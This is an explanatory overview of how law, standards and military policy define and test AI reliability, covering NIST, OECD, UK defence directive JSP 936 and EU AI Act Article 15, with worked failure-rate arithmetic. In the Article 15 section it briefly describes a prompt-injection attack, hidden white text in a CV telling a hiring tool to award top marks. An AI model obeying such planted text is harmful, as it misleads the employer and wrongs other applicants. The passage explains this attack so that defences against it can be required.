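# Reliability requirements for AI systems: law, standards, assurance and documentation

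## What reliability means and how it can be shown

Reliability is the ability of a system to perform a stated function without failure, under stated conditions, for a stated period or number of uses. Engineers developed the idea for machines and electronic parts. Lawmakers, regulators and armed forces now apply it to artificial intelligence, sometimes under that name and sometimes as a duty to make a system accurate, robust or consistent. These rules seldom set a numerical target, so developers, testing bodies, regulators and courts have to decide what counts as a failure and how much testing would show that failures are rare.

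Official definitions of reliability are close to the engineering one. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of a risk framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses the definition in an international technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 5723:2022. That definition also combines a required performance, a time interval and a set of conditions. Calling a system reliable without further detail is therefore an incomplete claim. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue that a complete reliability claim needs a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions, and documented evidence that is still current.

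Failure is harder to define for AI than for a pump, which stops when it fails. A chatbot's wrong answers look much like its right ones, so an operator who counts only outages will miss them. Pan and colleagues give the example of *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a case in which an airline's chatbot gave inaccurate information about bereavement fares. Their definition of failure also includes privacy breaches, unauthorised actions and unsafe use of software tools, even where the final output is correct. For systems that reason in text, they count a correct answer reached through invalid reasoning as a failure, and they count it as a success when a system detects a gap in its evidence and refers the case to a person. That last rule needs a limit, because a system that referred every case would never fail, so a buyer would also want to know the referral rate.

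The operating conditions, which engineers also call the "operational design domain", are the users, inputs, places and tools that the claim covers. They matter because a failure can arise from the interaction between parts that each work. Pan and colleagues describe a maintenance assistant that retrieves an out-of-date procedure, which the language model presents as current and the technician accepts. The repair goes wrong although no single component seems to have broken down. Testing the language model alone would not have caught this.

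Evidence comes from tests before release and from monitoring afterwards, and it holds only while the system and its surroundings stay materially the same.

### Accuracy, robustness and validity

Suppose an employer buys a tool that reads a job application and forecasts how many months the applicant would stay. Run one application through it a thousand times and it returns fourteen months a thousand times. People with applications like that one in fact stay for about two years. The tool is perfectly consistent, and wrong. Whether it is also reliable depends on the function that somebody wrote down for it. If the function is to return a number within two seconds, the tool may never have failed. If the function is to forecast a stay to within three months, it has failed a thousand times out of a thousand. (In psychological testing "reliability" means repeatability alone, and some AI researchers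 use the word in that sense when they run a system several times on the same task and compare the results.)

Accuracy is how often, or how closely, outputs match a reference answer, measured with a named metric on a named set of cases. Suppose the vendor corrects the error, and the tool now forecasts to within three months for 90% of a thousand past employees. This accuracy figure would be incomplete without the three months, the 90%, or the thousand people. NIST advises developers to pair any accuracy measurement with a realistic test set that represents the expected conditions of use, and to record how they ran the test. Breaking the results down by type of case can also help, because a 90% average could combine 95% accuracy for most applicants with 50% for a small group.

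Robustness is the ability to maintain performance when inputs, tools or surroundings change or go wrong. The tool lacks robustness if its forecasts go wrong after a recruitment website changes its layout and applications arrive with the employment dates in a different order. NIST extends robustness to unplanned uses and says that a system in an unexpected setting should behave in ways that minimize harm to people. It also warns that accuracy and robustness can conflict. A vendor who tunes the tool closely to one firm's past staff may make it more accurate for those staff but less accurate everywhere else.

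None of this settles what the forecast entitles the employer to conclude. Validity is whether a measurement supports the claim that someone makes from it, for the people and setting where the system operates. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, use a hiring system of this kind to separate three forms of it:

- Construct validity is whether the output measures the property that it is supposed to measure. An employer who reads a short forecast as a lack of diligence has gone beyond the evidence, because how long people stay also reflects working conditions and outside opportunities.
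- Internal validity is whether the evidence supports the asserted relationship within the setting studied. A prestigious degree may predict good staff ratings because both reflect earlier advantages, which tells the employer nothing about diligence.
- External validity is whether the finding carries over to other people, places, times and ways of working. The employer has records mostly for the people it hired, so a good score on them does not automatically extend to the kinds of applicant it used to reject.

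More data of the same kind will not fix the first of these, because if two explanations fit every record equally well, further records will fit both too. The employer needs a different kind of evidence, such as a direct test of the work. Mukundan and colleagues' favourable example of validity is software that detects diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from photographs of the retina. The disease has a clinical definition and leaves visible signs, and specialists' gradings provide a sound reference answer, so high accuracy supports the claim that the software detects the disease. The further claim that a given clinic should refer patients based on the software's results needs evidence from that clinic's setting.

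### The arithmetic of failure

Engineers write R(t) for the probability that a system runs for a time t without failing. The simplest model assumes a constant failure rate λ, so many failures per hour. Divide t into m short intervals. The chance of a failure in any one of them is about λt/m, so the chance of surviving them all is (1 − λt/m)^m. As the intervals shrink, this approaches

R(t) = exp(−λt)

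If a system fails on average once per thousand hours (λ = 0.001 per hour), its chance of running for a hundred hours without failure is exp(−0.1), about 90%. Its chance of running for a thousand hours without failure is exp(−1), about 37%, so it is more likely than not to fail within that time.

Many AI systems are used on separate occasions rather than run continuously. If each use fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of n uses without failure is (1 − p)^n. A tool that is right 99% of the time therefore has a 37% chance of completing 100 uses without an error. This makes average accuracy a poor guide to reliability, and the gap between the two widens with each step a task requires.

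The constant failure rate is a convenient assumption. Pan and colleagues point out that models, document collections and tools change after release, and that failures in the field can vary more than a simple statistical model predicts. They also stress that a failure rate needs a denominator. Calculating a rate from ten reported incidents requires the number of miles, working hours or tool calls in which they occurred, and for deployed AI that record rarely exists.

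In practice nobody knows λ or p in advance. A tester runs n trials and counts the failures, and the most welcome result is zero. Zero failures do not mean a failure rate of zero, but they do put a ceiling on it. If the true failure probability is p, the chance that n independent trials all succeed is (1 − p)^n. The tester looks for the value of p at which such a clean run would be a 5% fluke:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

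Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, and so

p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, a tester who sees no failures in 300 trials can state with 95% confidence that the tool's failure rate is below 3/300, or 1% (the exact bound is 0.99%). The 95% describes the test method, not the probability that this particular tool's failure rate is below 1%. If the true rate were 1% or higher, fewer than one in twenty such tests would finish without a failure.

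A test with no failures in 300 trials is still consistent with a failure rate of up to 1%. An organisation that uses the tool 10,000 times a day could therefore see nearly a hundred failures a day without contradicting the test. Lowering this ceiling to one in 10,000 requires 30,000 trials without a failure, and lowering it to one in a million requires three million. A single failure among the 300 raises the ceiling to about 1.6%. The same reasoning applies to running time, where 3,000 hours without failure put λ below about 0.001 per hour.

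The rule depends on three conditions, and AI systems strain all of them.

The trials have to represent real use. If all 300 test applications came from people with unbroken employment records, the calculation is correct only for such applicants. If a fifth of real applicants have gaps in their records, and the tool fails on 30% of those, the failure rate in use is at least 6%, six times the ceiling.

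The trials also have to be independent. A tester who runs 30 applications ten times each has 300 results, but if the tool treats each application the same way every time, only 30 of them count as independent trials, and the ceiling is close to 10%. The same problem arises when developers use one AI system to check another. If each misses 5% of errors, multiplying the two rates gives a combined miss rate of 0.25%. But two copies of one model may well miss the same errors, in which case the pair misses close to 5%. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model strongly tended to fail together, enough to make that multiplication invalid.

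The system in use must also be the one the tester examined. A new model version, a reworded instruction, an added tool or an updated document collection can make old results obsolete. Pan and colleagues would have the operator document every such change and retest the affected parts. Deciding which parts are affected takes judgement and is difficult, because a few words of instruction can alter a model's behaviour on unrelated tasks. For systems that modify themselves, the problem is continuous, and the paper proposes that engineers treat each lasting self-modification as a repair with its own version number and qualify the system again.

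### Reliability in general AI principles

Three widely cited sets of principles express the requirement in general terms, and none of them sets a failure rate.

NIST lists "valid and reliable" first among its characteristics of trustworthy AI and treats it as a necessary condition for trustworthiness. It defines validation as objective evidence that a system meets the requirements of a specific intended use. This sense comes from quality management and is narrower than the validity of inferences discussed above. NIST leaves the choice of metrics and the exact thresholds to human judgement. It explains in a companion roadmap that the framework is voluntary and not specific to any sector.

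The framework is also under revision. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 instructed NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change, according to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023). The passage on validity and reliability mentions none of these. On December 9, 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft successor, the "SI Risk Management Framework 2.0", for public comment. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", a term that President Trump ordered federal agencies in September to use in place of "artificial intelligence", according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026).

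The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy countries, refers to robustness where NIST refers to reliability. Under Principle 1.4 of the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), AI systems should be robust, secure and safe throughout their lifecycle. They should function appropriately in normal use, in foreseeable use or misuse, and in other adverse conditions, without posing unreasonable safety or security risks. The OECD's commentary, *Robustness, security and safety (Principle 1.4)*, describes robustness as the ability to withstand or overcome adverse conditions, including digital attacks. It leaves governments to determine how far existing laws, such as consumer protection laws, already define unreasonable safety risks.

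The OECD revised the Recommendation in November 2023 and again in May 2024. The second revision addressed the need for people to be able to override, repair or shut down a system that risks causing undue harm. The principles remain in force but are not legally binding, as AIhub's *Forty two countries adopt new OECD principles on artificial intelligence* (2019) noted when they were adopted. Lawmakers still draw on them. According to the OECD, the European Union, the Council of Europe and the United States are among those that use the accompanying definition of an AI system.

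The United Kingdom's white paper of March 2023 set out five principles for all sectors, beginning with "safety, security and robustness". The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) states this first principle as a requirement that AI systems "function in a robust, secure and safe way" and that risks be continually identified, assessed and managed. The white paper created no new AI regulator to enforce this. As of February 2024, the government's approach was to have existing regulators interpret the principles for their own sectors, so different bodies would define "robust" for a medical device and for a credit model.

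Only the NIST text contains the engineering definition of reliability, which requires a system to operate without failure for a given time interval. A system that copes well under attack but often makes ordinary mistakes could satisfy a plain reading of the OECD or UK wording, although the phrase "function appropriately" leaves room to argue otherwise.

### Assurance, standards, audits and documentation

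Principles this general need a procedure for applying them to a particular system. In Britain this is called assurance, which the UK government describes as measuring, evaluating and communicating a system's trustworthiness. The measuring part overlaps with what American agencies call TEVV (test, evaluation, verification and validation), the technical work that produces the evidence. In August 2026 NIST published a draft method for TEVV. *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), a notice from the American National Standards Institute, describes the method as a way for organisations to build their own evaluations instead of relying on one-size-fits-all tests. Developers may also present the evidence as an assurance case, a written argument that links it to a claim about the system.

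A standard is an agreed way of doing something, settled by consensus among experts in a standards body. The UK government writes that "without standards we have advice, not assurance", but standards differ in what compliance with them can prove. Some define vocabulary, some set methods of measurement, some describe how an organisation should manage its work, and some set performance thresholds for a product. A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for AI management systems, is evidence about a company's controls, so a company can hold one and still have a product with a high error rate.

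An audit is a review against stated criteria, and its value depends on them. In a compliance audit, the reviewer checks whether an organisation follows its own policies and the applicable rules. In a bias audit, the reviewer examines a system's inputs and outputs for unfair differences. The UK government gives the example of an imaginary recruitment tool that favours candidates from one area. Home address may correlate with ethnicity, age or disability, so the tool could be biased even if the firm passed a compliance audit.

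Documentation is the written record of a system's purpose, design, testing and known limits. Some of it goes to authorities and some to the public, such as the model card, a short statement of a model's intended use, test results and limits. Formats still vary, and NIST is working on a common one. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026) reports that NIST released draft templates for public-facing documents in July 2026 and plans to submit a later version to a standards body. To be useful for a reliability claim, a document must give the definition of failure, the operating conditions, the number of trials and the version of the system tested.

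### Four ways to require reliability

A legislature can write a reliability requirement for AI in four ways, and each calls for different evidence. This section compares them using the hiring tool as an example.

The law can require a result, for example that the tool must forecast to within three months for nine applicants in ten. Such a requirement directly addresses what matters and lets the developer choose how to meet it, but compliance can be hard to prove. An authority can check a 10% error rate with a few hundred cases. For rare and grave failures, however, the rule of three means that a very large test is needed, and enforcement tends to wait until somebody has been harmed. If the law uses a word such as "appropriate" instead of a number, somebody has to supply the number later.

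A reliability requirement can specify a process, for example that the vendor assess risks, test the tool every quarter, keep logs and correct faults. Inspectors can verify all of this from records. But a vendor can do all of it and still sell a tool that fails often, because no step sets a maximum failure rate.

A disclosure rule requires the vendor to publish the tool's error rate and limits, and leaves buyers to decide whether to buy it. This is cheap, and it works when buyers can interpret what they read. They can do little with an error rate unless they also know the metric, the test cases and the operating conditions, so the rule's usefulness depends heavily on how much detail it requires.

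The most demanding form is proof before use, where nobody may deploy the tool until the vendor or an independent body has shown that it meets the requirements. This puts the burden on the party with the best access to the evidence, before anyone is exposed to the tool. Such a rule must be combined with one of the other forms, which specifies the result or process that the vendor has to prove. It also needs a provision for changes to the tool, since approval of one version is weak evidence about the next. Mukundan and colleagues propose a variant for decisions that affect people's opportunities, in which an institution would have to justify the specific claim it draws from an AI output. A failed justification could lead to a narrower permitted use, a demand for more evidence, withdrawal of the claim, or a review of past decisions.

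Statutes combine different kinds of requirement. For high-risk systems, the EU AI Act requires risk management and data governance, information for the organisations that use a system, accuracy and robustness (Article 15), and a conformity assessment before the system goes on the market.

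## The reliability principle in military AI policy

Armed forces set reliability requirements for AI largely through policies that their own officials write, interpret and enforce. In June 2022 the UK Ministry of Defence published five ethical principles for AI, covering everything from office software to weapons. The fifth, Reliability, requires systems to be "demonstrably reliable, robust and secure". The ministry's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) requires a system to be "suitably reliable", meaning that it fulfils its design and deployment criteria and performs as expected "within acceptable performance parameters". Staff must review and test those parameters regularly, especially if the system keeps learning or moves to a new setting.

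This wording covers the function and the setting, but it gives no period or number of uses and doesn't define "suitably" or "acceptable". Two years later, the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), an internal directive known as JSP 936, gave detailed instructions. It uses "must" for compulsory steps and "should" for recommended ones.

### Who decides what is suitable

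By design, JSP 936 contains no scale of dependability. Confidence in a system must match the reliance people place on it, and "risk owners", the officials accountable for a given risk, judge whether the evidence is adequate.

*Measuring Reliability*, a training card for project teams produced with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the ministry's research arm, ties the reliability threshold to the needs of the mission and the consequences of failure, so a system for combat may need a much higher standard than one for training exercises. It also requires an AI system that replaces people or older technology to perform at least as reliably as they did. The directive is less strict. Teams must consider whether the existing performance targets remain acceptable, and matching them "may be appropriate".

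The floor is useful only if somebody has measured the old method. It also gives no help with a new capability that replaces nothing.

### From the first assessment to annual statements

Each major defence organisation must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer (RAISO), who ensures that it has suitable governance for AI. The RAISO does not test or certify systems. Project leaders and risk owners are responsible for their particular systems, and the directive requires that someone always be accountable for what a system does.

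A project begins with an ethical risk assessment, which the team repeats whenever a material change in scope or outputs alters the risk. The team rates likelihood and impact together, and the rating determines who must approve the project. Minor and moderate risks are approved within the organisation. Major risks go to defence-wide oversight, such as a joint committee, and severe or critical ones go to the ministry's second permanent secretary or, exceptionally, to ministers. The rating uses residual risk, meaning the risk that remains if every safeguard works as intended. The safeguards are untested at the outset, so a team that overrates them can end up with a more junior approver.

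The team must then define the operating conditions and explain them to risk owners and operators. It must also limit the system's behaviour, for example to a permitted area, time or function. If the ministry buys a civilian robot, the team must identify how military conditions differ from the maker's and test for any loss of performance. The directive states that nobody can guarantee error-free behaviour, even within the operating conditions.

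Performance targets supply much of what the principle lacks. The team must define them clearly for the operating conditions and show that the system meets them, with a level of confidence that matches the risk of failure. The evidence comes from test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). Dstl's *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021) explains the differences between these for non-specialists. A test checks one function against a pass mark, and an evaluation combines many tests and trial uses into an overall judgement. Verification compares the system with its specification, while validation compares it with what the user needs. A system can pass verification but fail validation if the specification doesn't match the user's needs.

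Dstl also separates evidence about the product from evidence about the process that produced it, such as checks that developers followed the agreed procedures. An assurance case normally contains both. The amount of evidence needed grows with the likelihood and severity of failure and with exposure, so thousands of units in service for years need more evidence than a handful that operate briefly.

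JSP 936 requires developers to keep separate data for training, for their own testing and for verification by another team. Verification must cover the whole range of operating conditions, including its limits and realistic edge cases, and the team must demonstrate safe behaviour outside that range. The policy recommends but does not require two measures without which a clean test result proves little: evidence that the verification was sufficient, such as how much of the operating range the tests covered, and, where possible, collecting the verification data separately from the training data.

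Once the system is in service, staff must monitor its surroundings and its performance, each at an "appropriate" rate. If the system operates outside acceptable bounds, they must withdraw it until officials at the right level have reviewed it.

The same standard applies to systems bought from companies. Suppliers must demonstrate that they are competent to deliver at the required level of confidence, which for a safety-related model includes providing evidence for the safety argument. If they build on third-party software, including open-source code, they must show convincingly that it has not undermined confidence in the result. The origin of all training and test data must also be documented, along with its legal and ethical compliance. Each year, the executive board of each major organisation sends the second permanent secretary a Statement of AI Ethical Assurance, backed by auditable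 evidence.

### An example: software that looks for mines

Suppose the Royal Navy wants software that marks each object in an underwater drone's sonar images as a possible mine or as harmless. Human analysts find 95% of practice mines in similar images.

Before trials, the team would carry out the risk assessment and write down the operating conditions, such as sandy seabeds, depths of 10 to 50 metres, and one model of sonar. It would set a target of missing fewer than 5% of mines, to match the analysts. It would also need a limit on false alarms, because software could meet that target by labelling every object a mine. In a survey area with five mines and 1,000 harmless objects, a false alarm rate of 10% would send divers to about 100 of the harmless objects.

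To show with 95% confidence that the software misses fewer than 5% of mines, the team must test it on 59 mines without a miss, because 0.95^59 is just under 0.05. If it misses one, the team needs 93 mines in total with no further miss. Even a classifier that finds 99% of mines has only a 55% chance of finding all 59, so the team would reject it almost half the time. A larger trial that allows a few misses is less likely to reject good software, but it takes more time at sea. The mines must also differ in type, position and surroundings, or the trials would not be independent.

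Before the software enters service, the team would have to show that it works at the limits of its operating conditions, with mines half-buried in sand or lying at 50 metres. A muddy seabed is outside those conditions, and a safe response there might be to refer the images to an analyst. If the trials ran on a laboratory computer and the drone carries a smaller processor, the directive requires the team to analyse the difference and address its effects. The team must also consider deliberate interference, since an enemy may disguise mines or scatter decoys. When the development organisation hands the software to the navy, the navy's RAISO must understand and accept the risk.

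The navy's mine-detection software is hard to monitor because a missed mine goes unrecorded until a ship strikes it or a later survey finds it. False alarms come to light sooner, when a diver finds a rock. Counting reported errors would therefore understate how often the software fails. To estimate how many mines it misses, the navy could have analysts re-examine a sample of the images marked harmless, or plant practice mines without telling the operators.

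Suppose the enemy lays a mine with a new shape, and the developer retrains the software to recognise it. JSP 936 requires tests of both the new behaviour and the old, because retraining can erase earlier abilities, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. Finding 59 of the new mines would be no evidence that the software still recognises the old ones, so the navy would need a fresh trial on those too, possibly during a conflict. Dstl advises retesting after every change to the data, the algorithm or the hardware. If the update also extended the software to muddy seabeds, the change in scope could require a new risk assessment.

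### What the ministry has put in place

The cover note to JSP 936 describes the directive as "the aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools and frameworks were still in development in November 2024. The risk framework, the assurance questions and the model card template existed only in preliminary versions, and there were no set competency profiles for AI roles. A team that cannot yet meet a requirement should understand the risk and plan how to comply, so some of the directive's "musts" are less immediate than they look.

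The Ministry of Defence's progress report, *Laying the Groundwork*, followed in October 2025. Seventeen organisations, from the Army to the UK Hydrographic Office, had named a RAISO, and over half of the ministry's organisations had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics. The ministry described its implementation as "at a formative stage". In their statements, all the RAISOs identified a shortage of suitably qualified people as the biggest difficulty. Organisations also reported a pressing need for more consistent contract terms, and work to turn the policy into guidance for particular uses was unfinished. The report is the ministry's summary of its own organisations' statements. It is reasonable evidence that a management structure exists, but very weak evidence that the systems are reliable, since it gives no error rate for any of them.

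The Defence AI Centre has since published an AI Practitioner's Handbook with templates and a map of the assurance process. Whittaker, a lawyer at Burges Salmon, explains in *AI and Defence* that the handbook pairs model cards with system cards, which cover the wider system in which the model operates. System cards matter for the mine-hunting drone because a good classifier could still fail if the sonar is poor. In the handbook, assurance is a cycle that teams repeat throughout a system's life. The section on law, ethics and governance was still in development when Whittaker wrote the summary.

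According to a training card headed *JSP 936*, the second part of the directive, which contains the ethical risk assessment toolkit, is not currently available to the public.

### The American and NATO principles

The US Department of Defense, now also called the Department of War, adopted its AI principles in February 2020. Its reliability principle requires that AI capabilities have explicit, well-defined uses, and that their safety, security and effectiveness be tested and assured within those uses throughout their life. NATO's 2021 principle is nearly the same, except that it refers to robustness instead of effectiveness and mentions NATO or national certification procedures.

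None of the three texts sets a threshold for reliability. The British principle requires the system to be demonstrably reliable, while the American and NATO texts require a defined use and a process of testing. A system that performed badly in its tests would still literally have been "subject to testing", although the word "assurance" implies that somebody must be satisfied with the outcome. The advantage of the American and NATO texts is that they include the defined use in the principle itself, whereas Britain puts the equivalent duty to define operating conditions in JSP 936.

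According to the Ministry of Defence's *Minutes of 11th EAP meeting* (2025), the ministry calls its principles closely aligned with NATO's, and members of its ethics panel suggested emphasising the connection in an updated document. In the United States, *A Common Language for Responsible AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, argued that the department could adapt its term "reliable" to NIST's "reliability". That would bring military usage closer to the engineering definition.

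In January 2026, the Department of War (2026) issued a new AI strategy that made it less clear whether the American principle still applies. The strategy does not mention ethical use, according to Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026), and it directs officials to add "any lawful use" language to contracts for AI services within 180 days.

The principle still appears to be formally in force. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the department's programme for responsible AI. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* describes the programme, in the present tense, as the approach that implements the ethical principles. It treats the January strategy as clarifying that responsible AI now means using models without usage policies that might limit lawful military applications.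 That changes the meaning of "responsible AI" substantially but does not repeal the 2020 memorandum.

The new contract language is compatible with the reliability principle but makes it harder to apply. The contract language determines what the department may do with a model, while the principle concerns the uses for which the model has been tested. A supplier cannot test every lawful use in advance, so the department would have to define and test each one itself. This is manageable for target recognition but much harder for general chatbots such as Grok and Gemini, which the strategy aims to make available to department personnel for all kinds of work.

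Enforcement is weak. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a GAO survey of officials on ten AI projects. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's responsible AI tenets, guidelines from 2021 that grew out of the principles. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. Ten projects are a small sample of the 378 uses the department reported, and some were at an early stage. But Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that the tenets are "a memo" and "not a department instruction". The office that helps teach them had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026.

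### Can a system fail a principle that has no number?

One objection to all three principles is that any system can pass if "suitably reliable" means whatever an official finds suitable. The reply is that thresholds must depend on the mission. A 5% error rate could be excellent in a tool that sorts job applications but intolerable in one that identifies targets, and a limit strict enough for targeting would rule out useful software for sorting applications.

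That is a good reason to leave numbers out of the general principle, but not out of individual projects. A project breaches JSP 936 if it lacks clear performance targets or cannot demonstrate that it meets them. The mine-hunting software, for example, could clearly fail a limit of 5% missed mines. The directive also bars the ministry from adopting AI in applications where assurance is too uncertain. On paper, then, a project can fail the British principle. The objection is stronger against the American principle, because the guidance that GAO and NPR describe does not back it with a comparably binding requirement.

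The British directive JSP 936 does not require a team to set its reliability target before seeing the trial results. If mine-detection software missed 8% of mines in a trial, the risk owner could then raise the acceptable miss rate to 10%. There might be good reasons to do so, such as an urgent need to clear a port, and the directive recommends version-controlled planning documents that could leave a record of the change. But the person who judges the evidence may also be under pressure to field the system, and outsiders see neither the target nor the result.

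The same criticism applies to monitoring. *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, warns that a model's accuracy drifts as data, adversaries and operations change, so a system that tested well can fail six months later. An annual check could miss the whole decline, and the phrase "an appropriate rate" does not clearly prohibit checking only once a year.

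The ministry could fix much of this without revealing anything useful to an enemy. It could require each team to file its targets, test plan and monitoring interval with the Defence Safety Authority, the ministry's own safety regulator, before trials begin, and to justify any later change in writing.

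## Article 15 of the EU AI Act: the duty to perform accurately and consistently

A company that sells a hiring tool in the European Union will answer to public authorities that can fine it, whereas the Royal Navy team in the mine-hunting example would answer to its own ministry. Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires "high-risk" AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. The article does not use the word "reliable", but performing an intended purpose accurately and consistently is close to what engineers mean by reliability. Like the military principles, Article 15 sets no numerical threshold.

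The duty does not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it to 2 December 2027 for listed sensitive uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. No authority has enforced the article, so readers still have to work out its meaning from the text.

### Which systems are high-risk, and who bears the duty

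An AI system is high-risk if it is a product such as a medical device or a toy, or a safety component of one, and EU product law requires an outside body to assess that product. The Omnibus narrowed this rule. Software that only assists users, saves time or improves efficiency does not count as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health or safety. The Omnibus also removed machinery from the list of products to which Article 15 applies directly. The Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the EU's machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028.

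The other route is Annex III of the Act, which lists sensitive uses in areas such as education, employment and law enforcement. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) explains that a system in one of these areas is high-risk if it poses a significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. A tool that screens job applications falls under employment.

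The provider, the company that develops the tool or puts it on the market, must ensure that the tool complies with Article 15. An employer who buys the tool has separate duties and relies on the provider's figures. The provider is still responsible if the tool runs on another company's language model, though separate rules govern general-purpose models. The two companies must agree in writing what information, technical access and help the model's supplier will give. Without this agreement, the provider might not learn that the supplier had changed the model.

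### The five paragraphs

The general duty in paragraph 1 of *Article 15*, as published on the European Commission's page, concerns how providers design and develop a system, so a warning to buyers would not by itself make a weak system compliant.

Paragraph 2 directs the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, in cooperation with bodies such as metrology institutes. It sets no deadline and does not require anyone to use the benchmarks. Under paragraph 3, the provider must declare the level of accuracy, and the metrics behind it, in the instructions for use.

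Paragraph 4 covers robustness. A system must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies that arise inside it or in its surroundings. For the hiring tool, this could mean coping with a badly scanned CV, or with a recruitment website that starts sending dates in a new format. The provider may use redundancy, such as a backup procedure that sends unreadable applications to a recruiter.

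The same paragraph requires the provider to remove the risk of feedback loops, or reduce it as far as possible, in systems that continue to learn after they go on sale. Suppose the hiring tool learns from the careers of the people the employer hires. If it starts out rejecting applicants with gaps in their employment, the employer never hires them, so the tool receives no evidence that it was wrong.

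Paragraph 5 covers deliberate attacks. Outsiders may tamper with training data or pre-trained components, craft inputs that cause mistakes, or extract confidential information. For example, an applicant might hide white text in a CV instructing the tool to award top marks. The provider's defences must be appropriate to the circumstances and the risks.

### How a provider sets the level

Article 9 contains the procedure for turning "appropriate" into a number. According to the European Commission's *Article 9* page, the provider must run a risk management process for as long as the system exists. The provider must identify the foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate them for intended use and foreseeable misuse, and take account of findings from monitoring after the sale. It must then reduce the risks until those that remain are acceptable.

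Before selling a system, the provider must define metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's intended purpose, then test the system against them. This requirement is stricter than the British military directive, which lets a team choose its target after seeing the results.

The Act does not define "probabilistic threshold", but the term can sensibly be read as a minimum level of performance with a stated degree of confidence. Before testing, the provider might require 95% confidence that the tool accepts at least 75% of suitable applicants. If the tool then accepts 80 out of 100 suitable applicants, it fails, because that result supports a claim of only about 72% at that confidence level. It would have passed with a threshold of 70%.

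The risk analysis under Article 9 should influence the choice of threshold, although the Article does not settle which one is right. If the tool rejects a suitable applicant, that person loses the chance of a job, whereas accepting an unsuitable one may take up an hour of the employer's time for an interview. A provider that takes fundamental rights seriously would therefore set a strict limit on wrongful rejections.

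### A tool that rejects everyone

The choice of metric matters as much as the threshold. Suppose 1,000 people apply for jobs and 100 of them are suitable. A tool that rejects everyone is right about the 900 unsuitable applicants, so its accuracy is 90%. A second tool accepts 80 of the suitable applicants and 90 unsuitable ones. It is right about 80 + 810 = 890 people, so its accuracy is 89%. An employer who compared only accuracy would choose the first tool, even though it rejects every suitable applicant.

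Other common metrics reveal the problem. Recall is the share of suitable applicants whom the tool accepts. Precision is the share of accepted applicants who are suitable. The F-score combines the two and is high only if both are high.

| Tool | Accuracy | Recall | Precision | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects everyone | 90% | 0% | undefined | 0% |
| Accepts 80 suitable and 90 unsuitable applicants | 89% | 80% | 47% | 59% |
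| Accepts everyone | 10% | 100% | 10% | 18% |

A declared recall of 0% would show that the first tool accepts no suitable applicants. But recall is not enough by itself, because a tool that accepts everyone scores 100%. *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems Under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2025), a paper for the Brussels think tank CERRE, recommends that providers in many cases report several complementary metrics. The employer also needs to know that only a tenth of the test applicants were suitable, because that means a tool could reach 90% accuracy by rejecting everyone.

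Robustness figures can mislead in the same way. Engineers often measure robustness by comparing accuracy on ordinary inputs with accuracy on altered ones, and Nolte and colleagues warn that a model may look more robust under one metric than under another. If a new website layout caused the second tool to accept only 40 suitable applicants and 60 unsuitable ones, its accuracy would fall only from 89% to 88%, while its recall would fall from 80% to 40%. The tool that rejects everyone would lose nothing on any metric, however its inputs changed, so it would count as perfectly robust and consistent despite being useless.

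Like average accuracy, overall recall can be high even when the result for a small group is poor. Suppose 20 of the 100 suitable applicants have gaps in their employment, and the second tool accepts 2 of them and 78 of the other 80. Its overall recall is still 80%, but its recall for people with gaps is 10%. Twenty people is a small sample, but even allowing generously for chance, the true recall for this group is unlikely to be much above 30%.

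### What the provider must write down

According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, the instructions for use that buyers receive must include the tool's intended purpose, the accuracy that the provider tested and that users can expect, the metrics used to measure it, and any foreseeable circumstances that could affect it. They must also include the tool's expected lifetime and maintenance needs. Providers must report performance for particular groups only "when appropriate", which seems likely to include any hiring tool.

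Authorities can consult a longer technical file. According to the European Commission's *Article 11* page, the provider must prepare this file before the system goes on the market and keep it up to date, although small and medium-sized firms and somewhat larger "small mid-caps" may use a simplified form. The Commission's *Annex IV* page lists the contents, which include the version of the system, the testing procedures, the main characteristics of the test data, the test logs, and all test reports, with dates and signatures. The provider must also give accuracy figures overall and for specific groups, explain why its metrics are appropriate, and describe its plan for monitoring the system after sale.

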